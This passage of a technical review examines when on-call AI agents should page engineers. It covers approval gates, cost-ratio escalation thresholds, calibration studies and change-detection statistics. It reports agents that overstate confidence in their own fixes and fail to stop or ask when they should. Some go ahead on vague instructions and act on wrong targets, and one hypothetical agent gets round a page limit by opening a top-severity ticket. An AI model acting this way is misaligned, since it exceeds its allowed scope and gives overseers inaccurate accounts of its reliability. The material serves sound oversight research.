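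Someone also has to decide which agents may page people. Teams often treat this as a technical setting, though the engineers who get paged may have had no say in it. tianpan.co recommends that the owner of the on-call schedule approve this access and be able to withdraw it in under a minute. PagerDuty's engineers similarly define an agent's autonomy to merge code changes in a policy outside the agent, so that the organisation can narrow or remove it when results or circumstances change.

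### What the message must contain

An engineer paged with only "high severity, confidence 0.91" has to start investigating from scratch. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and monitoring software company Elastic, lists what a request for approval should explain: the decision, the evidence for it, the exact target and settings, the expected effect and how far it could spread, and what happens if the engineer declines or does nothing.

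Any handover from an agent should also include what it has already tried and what it could not check. For the shop's outage, the message might read:

> Since 02:00, 40% of orders have failed. The errors start in the accounting service, which received a new release at 01:40. The agent restarted the service at 02:05, but orders are still failing. The agent could not read the database logs. Do you approve undoing the 01:40 release, on the accounting service only? Orders should succeed again within about three minutes. If you decline, the agent will change nothing. If nobody answers by 02:12, the system will call the next engineer.

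The 02:02 page should not wait for all of this. It only has to report that orders are failing, and the details can follow while the engineer gets to a laptop.

ARGUS similarly prompts the model to cite evidence for each claim, list the signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers at a partner company, who trusted ARGUS's diagnoses but were sceptical of the fixes it recommended. This is a small sample, but keeping the observations separate from the proposed fix takes little effort and lets an engineer accept one and reject the other.

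### When nobody answers the request

Elastic's approval step waits indefinitely by default. The example in Elastic's guide limits the whole run to 30 minutes so that nobody can approve an action based on stale evidence, and the guide warns against ever treating silence as approval. This protects the system from an unauthorised change but doesn't help customers who still cannot place orders, so Elastic advises adding a separate escalation path if the timeout alone is not enough.

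Glean, which makes workplace search software, publishes a sample on-call assistant that includes such a path. When an approval expires, the software disables the buttons, runs nothing, and posts a message in the engineering channel naming the person to escalate to. That message may also go unread at three in the morning. Payyappilly's policy is more likely to reach someone because it sends the request to the on-call engineer after 10 minutes.

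Even 10 minutes can be too long, since it uses up most of the downtime that a 99.99% target allows in a quarter. When customers are already affected, the request for approval should go out as a page from the start.

### The five-plane version

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a gate around an agent more formally. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may proceed. Four other planes, which control the network, identities, data and the machines that run the agent, carry out the decision.

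For a proposed action *a*, the reasoning plane evaluates four inputs, ⟨*p*, *π*, *s*, *h*⟩. Here *p* is the chain of people and agents on whose authority the agent acts, *π* is its plan, *s* is the state of the session, and *h* is the history of earlier decisions. The result is

D(*a*) = ⟨*o*, P_net, P_id, P_ep, P_data, *e*⟩

where *o* is the outcome, the four P terms are instructions to the other planes, and *e* is a record of the evidence. The outcome can simply allow the action, or it can be one of six interruptions: pause, escalate, narrow (continue with fewer permissions), modify, defer (wait for a condition) or rollback.

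"Escalate" takes the agent's current state, the context of the decision and a named authority, which may be a person, a more senior agent or another workflow. The system registers the request and suspends the agent until the authority replies. The reply can be any of the six interruptions. For example, a manager asked about undoing a release could narrow the permission to a single server.

Tallam's definition of "pause" includes an optional timeout, and "defer" has a deadline, but "escalate" has neither. Read literally, the definition leaves an agent suspended forever if nobody answers its request. A company that builds this needs to add a timer and a second authority to contact when the first doesn't respond.

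A page tells an engineer about a fault and doesn't have to suspend the agent, which can keep reading logs until the engineer answers. Only an action that needs permission has to wait. Suspending the whole agent would waste that time and could leave a repair half finished, with some servers restarted and others not. In Tallam's terms, the system can simply allow the agent to send a page, while a request to undo a release is an escalation.

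If any plane required to confirm an action can't do so, Tallam's architecture blocks the action by default. When the action is a page, a fault in the identity system could therefore stop the page from being sent.

Tallam ties approval to an underlying capability rather than to one named action. A rule tied to one action is easy to evade, perhaps unintentionally, when another action has the same effect. For example, an agent that has reached its page limit might open a top-severity ticket that pages someone automatically. Tallam's approach is useful here because the limit would cover every tool that can interrupt a person urgently.

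### What has been tested

None of these sources reports a test of the complete design, in which a model classifies live events, fixed rules authorise pages, and researchers count the false and missed pages. The Techstrong.ai gate, tianpan.co's page limits and Payyappilly's policy are proposals. Elastic and Glean provide working examples, but the actions in both are simulated. Glean's automated checks replay recorded incidents and confirm that the software refuses unauthorised approvals and unregistered actions.

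Tallam tested the decision-making core of the five-plane architecture with simulated agents and planes. The core calculated the agent's permissions correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of authority. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the checks are fast enough to run before every page. The tests did not involve people answering escalations, and Tallam says that keeping people from approving requests without reading them is an open problem.

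Huynh and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, although in their system the model never sets the severity. They ran ten invented security alerts three times each through a version that used fixed rules and prewritten advice, and through one that added a small language model. All 30 runs without the model met all the automatic validity criteria, compared with 18 of 30 with it. With the model, the software also had to correct the model's output every time, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer.

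The result supports using plain rules for familiar alerts. It is weak evidence about what a strong model could add, because the model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the rules already covered every alert in the test. A model is more likely to help with faults that nobody has written a rule for.

Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS on ten faults they introduced deliberately, and it named the correct cause each time. ARGUS starts work after an alert has reached the engineers' chat channel, so the test shows that an agent can investigate well, but not whether it should decide whom to page.

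A company can test the classification on its own past incidents. PagerDuty describes a customer that ran its severity-classification agent on dozens of them to see whether it agreed with the company's operators. This kind of test can expose a bad classifier, but it can't rule out rare errors. Even if an agent got 50 out of 50 incidents right, its true error rate could be almost 6%. Past incidents also leave out most of the harmless events that a gate handles every day.

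The Techstrong.ai article recommends starting in "shadow mode", in which the model makes recommendations but cannot act on them. The existing rules still page people, and the team can examine each case where a rule paged someone and the model would not have. Some will be false pages that the model would have prevented, and the rest will be outages it would have missed.

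## How sure an agent should be before it acts: the "Act or Escalate?" experiment

One way to derive a confidence threshold, such as the Techstrong.ai gate's 0.80 for paging someone, is to compare the harm of a mistake with the burden of asking a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule from this comparison and tests how closely eight language models follow it.

### The rule

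In the "Act or Escalate?" model, an agent makes a prediction and estimates p, the probability that the prediction is right. It can then act on the prediction or escalate to a person. A correct action costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_w. Escalating always costs c_l, the value of the person's time.

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w

cost of escalating = c_l

The agent should escalate when that is cheaper, so when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w. Rearranging gives the rule:

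escalate if p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a question, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure, and if an error costs ten times as much, only when it is at least 90% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent's estimates of p are accurate.

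The rule also assumes that the person always decides correctly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. If the larger model is right with probability q, the threshold for a finished answer becomes q − c_l ÷ c_w, where c_l is the cost of asking and c_w is the cost of an error. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, because asking helps less.

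### What the rule means for a page

For a notification gate, "acting" means staying silent on the prediction that no one needs to get up. Suppose that wrongly staying silent is 50 times as bad as waking an engineer. The agent should then stay silent only when it is at least 98% sure (1 − 1/50) that the alert needs nobody, which means it should page someone whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 2%.

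This reverses the Techstrong.ai gate, which requires high confidence before it pages. When the shop's response times doubled, the model had 0.55 confidence in a serious fault, which at a cost ratio of 50 would be far more than enough to justify a page.

The price is a large number of false pages. At exactly the threshold, 49 out of 50 pages are false. The overall share depends on the mix of alerts, as in this invented example with 1,000 of them:

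| Alerts | Chance that each needs a person | Alerts that need one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5% | 4 | stay silent |
| 150 | 4% | 6 | page |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | page |

The agent sends 200 pages, of which 164 (82%) are false, and misses four real problems. Its total penalty is 400, with 200 for the pages and 200 for the misses. Paging for every alert would give a penalty of 1,000, and paging only for the 50 most suspicious alerts would give 550. The agent's gate is therefore the best of the three by this measure, even though most of its pages are false.

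Few on-call teams would put up with it, because engineers who get too many false pages stop reading them. The model ignores this and assigns the same penalty to the two-hundredth page as to the first. If frequent interruptions raise the penalty for a page from 1 to 5, the threshold drops to 90%, and only the 50 most suspicious alerts still justify a page. The penalty and the number of pages therefore depend on each other, so a team has to set them together and should recalculate when the volume of alerts changes.

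False pages also make each page less useful. If engineers respond to only half of their pages, a page prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold for acting falls to 96% even if the cost of a page stays at 1.

### When the estimate is wrong

The second theorem in *Act or Escalate?* concerns agents whose estimates are off by a constant amount. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right, p, by μ compares p + μ with the threshold. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold by μ, so the agent acts in cases it should have escalated. An agent that underestimates p escalates cases it could have handled. The expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction, because each additional case that the bias puts on the wrong side of the threshold is a worse mistake than the one before.

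A threshold of 98% leaves little room for overconfidence or underconfidence. An agent that is overconfident by five points stays silent whenever the true chance that nobody needs to act is 93% or more. At 93%, silence has an expected cost of 0.07 × 50 = 3.5, while a page costs 1. An agent that is underconfident by five points never reports more than 95%, so it pages someone for every alert.

It is also hard to check whether an agent is accurate to within two percentage points, because a team would need to see about 150 silent decisions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. Shaikh likewise links the avoidable loss to the quality of the agent's estimates, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a cleverer decision rule.

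### Eight models and four kinds of decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models, differing in size or age, from each of four families: Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral. The tasks came from records of what people had done. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth set, on whom a self-driving car should save, was a secondary check.

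Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and predicted 1 or 0. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

Most prompts also contained a signal, a sentence about how reliable a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved 91% of the time. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the signal to see how the model's decisions changed. They ran 250 cases for each condition, or 50 when the model used extended reasoning.

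### How readily each model escalated

Every model escalated less often as the supplied accuracy rose, so all of them made some use of the signal, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required before acting. For each model, "Act or Escalate?" fits a straight line to the escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be correct under the rule.

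| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of cases even if the signal indicated complete certainty. Some of the curves also rose and fell unevenly, so a single threshold is only a rough summary of them.

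The two Qwen models' thresholds are 25 points apart, and the two GPT-5 models' are 38 points apart. Size does not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. The prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better diagnoses could also get an agent that accepts errors far more readily, even though no one changed a rule. No model with a threshold in the table's normal range came close to the 98% that a cost ratio of 50 requires.

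### How well models judge their own chances

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred a model's confidence by comparing how often it escalated when it was given an accuracy figure and when it wasn't. If a model escalated 30% of the time without a figure, and also 30% of the time when told 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy.

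By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects its decisions the same way as a figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

An accurate average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. An agent with this pattern could pass an overall check and still repeatedly fail to escalate one type of fault. Models' confidence was also largely unrelated to how readily they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated most cases.

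Researchers who asked agents for an explicit probability found more overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote fixes for 100 difficult software problems and then reviewed the results. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex gave its fixes a 73% chance of being correct, when 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 to 41 points before starting. The stronger GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 to 15 points, still far too much for a threshold of 98%.

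A team can correct a consistent bias in an agent's estimates by comparing past estimates with outcomes and rescaling new ones. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling cannot make an agent better at telling good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex gave a correct fix a higher estimate than an incorrect one only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After rescaling, most estimates would be close to the average, so an agent using a threshold would page someone for nearly all cases or nearly none.

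An agent's confidence estimates during a task were no more useful. In 97% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked, but its confidence fell about as far when it was succeeding as when it was failing. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed fixes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

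### Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to bring two of the models closer to the rule. In an added sentence, they told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which sets the correct threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when the supplied accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

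| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the stated costs had little influence until the model could reason about them. GPT-5-mini got half of its improvement from the stated costs alone, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, and Qwen3.5-9B in about one in five.

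Fine-tuning, which means further training on example answers, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that copied the accuracy from the signal, subtracted it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. With a ratio of 20, the result is 1.8, which is above 1, so the model should escalate.

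The trained model chose correctly every time in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. It did as well on the film ratings, which were not used in training, and across cost ratios from 2 to 50.

### Why the near-perfect score needs the signal

The model had learned a calculation, and the prompt supplied the only difficult input. When the researchers removed that input, the model's accuracy fell to about 84%. It still followed its template and did the arithmetic correctly, but used an invented accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

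Even the 84% overstates how well the model decides. At a cost ratio of 50, any accuracy estimate between 75% and 85% is far below the threshold, so the model escalates, which is usually correct even when the estimate is bad. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on the actual accuracy, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A pager agent trained this way, with a cost ratio of 50 and no reliable accuracy figure in its prompt, would page for almost every alert.

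An operations team can sometimes supply this probability from its alert history. If an alert rule has fired 400 times and needed a person six times, the chance that the next alert needs nobody is about 98.5%, assuming that nothing important has changed. But a fixed rule outside the model can then make the comparison with less computation. For faults with no such history, the model would have to estimate the probability itself, which the fine-tuning did not train it to do.

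Newer models follow explicit rules well without special training. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 97.3% and 100% when given written policies that settled whether to act or ask. A team that can write down when to page should therefore do so, instead of relying on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

### From hotel bookings to a failing service

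Each task in *Act or Escalate?* had two possible answers, and the model could either act on its prediction or escalate. An on-call agent has more options, such as opening a ticket, continuing to monitor, restarting a program or undoing a release. It may also be right about the cause but wrong about the repair, so a single probability of being right is not enough to decide what to do.

The situations in the experiment also did not get worse while the models deliberated. A hotel booking stays the same however long the agent thinks about it, but a broken checkout loses more orders every minute. The harm from wrongly staying silent therefore depends on how long the silence lasts, and an agent that checks again in two minutes risks much less than one that closes the alert. Accounting for that difference requires a model of waiting, which the cost-ratio rule does not include.

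The models were also right in 75% to 80% of cases on average, so the results provide little evidence about how they behave at around 98% accuracy, where the threshold for paging a person would usually lie.

Live systems also present several problems at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of running test applications, called on them every two minutes, and introduced about sixty faults in an hour. Around six faults were active at any time, each for four to twelve minutes. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. In a benchmark that presents faults one at a time, other agents have fixed up to 78.5% of them.

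Tian and colleagues deliberately made the schedule harsher than a normal hour of operations. Their scoring also gives no credit for handing a fault to a person, so it does not measure whether an agent recognises that it is losing control. Their results still suggest that confidence measured on separate, tidy cases will be too high for a night with several faults.

### Whether newer models ask for help

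The eight models were small or are now several releases old, so their thresholds have little practical value. Several studies from 2026 tested stronger models on related decisions, and most of them indicate that skill at a task differs from judgement about when to stop.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and refuse or ask a question in the other, for instance because two records contradict each other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back in only 59.1% of the others. Being able to do a task did not make a model more likely to stop when it should. Models were also no more careful when an action would change data than when they only had to write a report.

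Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs correct. Such conflicts are common in operations, where a dashboard may show a healthy service while customers complain. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had retrieved that sign. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents given vague instructions for operating software systems similarly went ahead, acting on the wrong target or doing more than the user had intended.

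The strongest evidence of improvement comes from a Scale AI benchmark. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. In April 2026, four leading models solved 67% to 91% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 1% to 39% when they had to ask for them. In the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about fewer than a quarter of the missing facts.

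Newer models score far higher on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, while GPT-5.4 scored about 10. Agents can hardly solve these tasks without finding the gaps, so better programming skills alone do not explain the rise. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that models can be trained to ask, by rewarding a mid-sized model for relevant questions.

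These scores cover only missing facts, though, and the simulated colleague is always available and answers immediately. An agent that notices when it lacks a database password may still be poor at judging whether a strange graph justifies phoning someone at three in the morning.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial coding tools. Stronger instructions to ask raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. An instruction not to infer answers from existing code helped Claude Code but had no effect on Codex. A team therefore needs to test the complete agent, and to test it again after changing the model or its instructions.

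There is less data from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That fits *Act or Escalate?*, in which every model responded to uncertainty to some degree. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

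An agent may also escalate less often in real work than in a test like *Act or Escalate?*, where the prompt explicitly offers the choice. Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when it was doing the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its tasks, although a way to ask was always available. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the task prompts never mentioned permission. A team could learn more about when its agent will page someone by giving it a working test pager and a realistic fault, then counting how often it uses the pager.

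## When to stop watching and call someone: models of waiting for more evidence

The rule in *Act or Escalate?* covers a single decision between acting and escalating. An on-call agent that keeps monitoring has to decide again at each new reading whether to call someone on the evidence it has or wait for evidence that might make the call unnecessary. If the fault is real, waiting prolongs its effect on customers.

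Statisticians have studied this repeated decision since the 1950s, at first for quality control in factories, where a machine that drifts out of adjustment keeps making bad parts until someone stops it.

### Adding up the evidence

In the standard problem, quickest change detection, a stream of measurements follows one pattern until an unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change and seldom before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject back to Shewhart's control chart, which is slow to detect small changes because it compares each measurement with a limit and ignores all earlier ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called the cumulative sum, or CuSum.

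Each reading gets a score, the logarithm of how much likelier the reading is after the change than before it. The method adds the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score of the new reading)

The method raises an alarm when the sum of its scores reaches a threshold. While the service is healthy, the scores are negative on average, so the sum keeps dropping back to zero. After a fault, they are positive on average, so the sum climbs.

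Suppose the shop's accounting service normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20, and a fault adds 20 milliseconds, a shift of one standard deviation. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the score is

score = (reading − 200) ÷ 20 − 0.5

A reading of 210 scores zero because it fits both patterns equally well. Readings of 195, 215, 230 and 225 score −0.75, 0.25, 1 and 0.75, so the sum after each reading is 0, 0.25, 1.25 and 2.

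After the fault, the average score is 0.5, so a threshold of 5 takes roughly 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 readings to reach. The theory also guarantees that false alarms are on average at least e⁵, or about 148, readings apart. That guarantee is very cautious. *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the statistics software SAS, tabulates calculated averages for exactly this case:

| Threshold | Readings until a real fault triggers the alarm | Readings between false alarms | Guaranteed minimum |
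|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 335 | 55 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 931 | 148 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 2,553 | 403 |

A higher threshold requires more evidence before the alarm. Each additional point delays the alarm by about two readings when the fault is real and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare.

With one reading a minute, a threshold of 5 would still cause a false alarm every 15 or 16 hours, which is far too often for a pager. If the pattern in the table continues, a threshold of 9 would cause one about every five weeks and take about 18 minutes to detect the fault. A company that watched 1,000 metrics this way would get nearly 30 false alarms a day. To get only one every five weeks across all 1,000 metrics, it would have to raise each threshold by about 7 points and accept another 14 minutes of delay.

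A rule that used only the latest reading, with its limit set to give as few false alarms as a threshold of 5, would need about 52 readings to detect the same shift. But the CuSum's advantage is limited to small, lasting changes. When the shop's response times doubled at 03:00, a single reading of 400 would have scored 9.5 and set off either rule. The scores also depend on the size of shift the engineer set out to detect. According to the SAS table, the CuSum above needs 38 readings to detect a shift half as large. Google's burn-rate windows also pool evidence over time, but engineers fix their lengths in advance, while a CuSum in effect starts its window wherever the evidence begins.

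### What makes a waiting rule the best one

Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well. He did not try to prove it optimal, which would have required someone to define "best" first.

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, based the decision on the probability that the change has already happened, given the readings so far. In the version that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, each step of delay after the change costs 1 and a false alarm costs λ. If *p* is the probability that the change has happened, the choice at every step is between

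cost of calling now = λ × (1 − *p*)

cost of waiting = *p* + expected cost of deciding as well as possible from the next step on

With one reading a minute, λ = 10 means that a false page is as bad as ten minutes of unnoticed outage. The best policy is to page when *p* reaches a fixed threshold. In simulations with the same one-standard-deviation shift and a 1% chance of a change at each step, the average delay was 8.9 readings at a false-alarm probability of 5.9%, 13.9 at 0.56% and 18.6 at 0.056%. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore added about five readings to the delay.

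Shiryaev's calculation requires the rate at which changes occur, which few teams could give for a new service. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, avoided this requirement by judging a rule by its worst average delay across all possible change times and earlier readings, subject to a limit on the rate of false alarms. He showed that Page's method approaches the best possible delay by that standard as false alarms become rare. Moustakides later proved that the method is exactly optimal.

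These results assume that readings are free, which isn't true when a language model has to read logs. One variant of Shiryaev's rule skips readings while *p* is low. For moderate false-alarm rates, its delay stays within 10% of the original's even when it takes less than half as many readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes a similar result for tests that decide between two explanations. When the permitted error rates are very small, a test that examines the data in at most three well-sized batches needs about as little data as one that checks after every reading. An agent can therefore check a quiet service rarely and a suspicious one often without adding much delay.

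The assumption that readings are independent is harder to meet. In a live service, one slow minute tends to follow another, so a simple CuSum counts much the same evidence several times and gives more false alarms than the table predicts. Its model of readings before a fault also has to follow the daily rise and fall in traffic. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions for dependent readings and for faults of unknown size, but these generally must store and process more past data.

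### An agent that judges its own chances

Change detection ends with the alarm. It has no place for an agent that might solve the problem before anyone needs to get up. Shaikh's model of August 2026 does. In it, a small "junior" language model works step by step and can hand over to a larger "senior" one at any point. The decision depends on these quantities:

- *B*, the current probability that the junior's finished answer will be right
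- *q*, the probability that the senior will be right
- γ, the cost of escalating
- κ, the cost of each further step by the junior
- *L*, the loss from a wrong final answer

Escalating costs γ plus the expected loss if the senior is wrong, γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. With *n* steps left, finishing the task costs *n*κ + (1 − *B*)*L*. The junior should escalate when the first sum is smaller, which gives

escalate if *B* < *q* − γ/*L* + *n*κ/*L*

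With a senior reliability of 0.95, an escalation cost of 5, a loss of 100, a step cost of 0.5 and four steps left, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.92. At a belief of 0.92, both options cost 10. With no steps left, the last term disappears and the threshold is the same as for a finished answer.

This rule treats continuing as a commitment to finish, but the junior could also take one more step and then reconsider. Suppose its belief is 0.90, just under the threshold. Escalating costs 10 and finishing costs 12, so under the rule the junior escalates. Now suppose the next step is a test that has a five-in-six chance of raising the belief to 0.98 and otherwise lowers it to 0.50. The junior then finishes at a cost of 3.5 if the result is good, or escalates at a cost of 10 if it is bad. Including 0.5 for the step itself, the expected cost of waiting is about 5.1, roughly half the cost of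 escalating at once. The average belief after the test is still 0.90, so the whole gain comes from being able to react to the result.

To account for this, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, calculating at each point whether escalating costs less than taking another step and choosing well from then on. The rule is still a threshold on *B*, but the threshold can differ from step to step. Shaikh gets *B* from a separate statistical model, rather than from stated confidence scores as earlier designs did. The model learns from past attempts, labelled right or wrong, how signals such as the junior's uncertainty about its next word relate to eventual success.

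### What Shaikh's experiments found

Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries of up to 40 steps. An error cost 1, escalating 0.15 and each step 0.002.

| Rule | Correct answers | Computing cost per query | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | not given |
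| Full backward calculation | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simple rule began with a threshold of 0.828, above the junior's starting belief of 0.60, and escalated 62% of queries at the first step. The full calculation kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. The penalty for another look was so small that escalating early made sense only in nearly hopeless cases. But a tuned constant threshold did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from not escalating too early. The mixed policies beat the senior only because the simulated senior was equally reliable on easy and hard queries, and Shaikh disregards that margin.

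Misleading signals did much more damage than a crude rule. When Shaikh made 30% of the queries the junior would get wrong look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the junior needed just as much help as before.

The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters as junior and senior. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. One policy let the junior finish every answer and then escalated the least promising. The other stopped the junior as soon as its belief fell below a constant threshold. To reach about 75% accuracy, the early-stopping policy generated 14,841 tokens (pieces of text), 30% fewer than the 21,273 generated by the policy that let the junior finish. With a threshold of 0.5, the junior escalated 37%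 of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer.

That saving counts tokens from the large and small models equally, although the large model needs more computation per token. The real saving could be larger or smaller, depending on how many of the tokens came from the large model. The test also covered only one pair of models. It did not include the full backward calculation, so the value of planning ahead has been tested only in the simulation.

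The belief was weak early in an answer, when it mattered most. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 51% of the time at the start, which is about chance, and 76% of the time by the end. Partway through, failed attempts briefly looked more certain than successful ones. An agent that acts early therefore has weaker evidence than one that waits until the end. Calling for help also did not always work, and the senior failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior had failed.

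### Why an outage needs a different rule

In Shaikh's model, continuing uses only computing effort. In an outage, waiting also harms customers, and an engineer needs time to respond. The penalty for each step strongly affects when to escalate. When Shaikh made it ten times larger, at 0.02, the threshold was about 1 for the first 20 steps, which means the junior should escalate immediately.

The model also assumes that escalating ends the junior's work, whereas an on-call agent can page someone and keep working, which makes the choice simpler. Let *h* be the harm per minute, *c* the harm done by a page, and *B* the chance that the fault will end within *n* minutes without human help, because the agent repairs it or it clears on its own. The agent can page now, or wait *n* minutes and page only if the fault is still there.

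If the fault ends in time, waiting saves *c*. If it doesn't, the engineer starts *n* minutes later, which adds *h* × *n* of harm. So the agent should page now if

(1 − *B*) × *h* × *n* > *B* × *c*

or, rearranged, if *B* < *hn* ÷ (*hn* + *c*). With a page cost of 10, a harm of 1 per minute and a wait of five minutes, the threshold is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. If the fault does no harm, the threshold is zero and the agent can watch indefinitely. This assumes that an engineer paged now could not finish the repair within those *n* minutes. If she could, paging would be more attractive still.

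### Why a deadline comes close

A team can estimate *B* from its alert history. Suppose that out of 100 similar alerts, 60 clear within five minutes, 10 of the remaining 40 clear in the next five, and 3 of the remaining 30 in the five after that. The chance that the fault will clear in the next five minutes is then 60% at the start, 25% after five minutes and 10% after ten. With a page cost of 10, the best time to page depends on the harm:

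| Harm per minute | Page if the chance of clearing is below | When to page |
|---|---|---|
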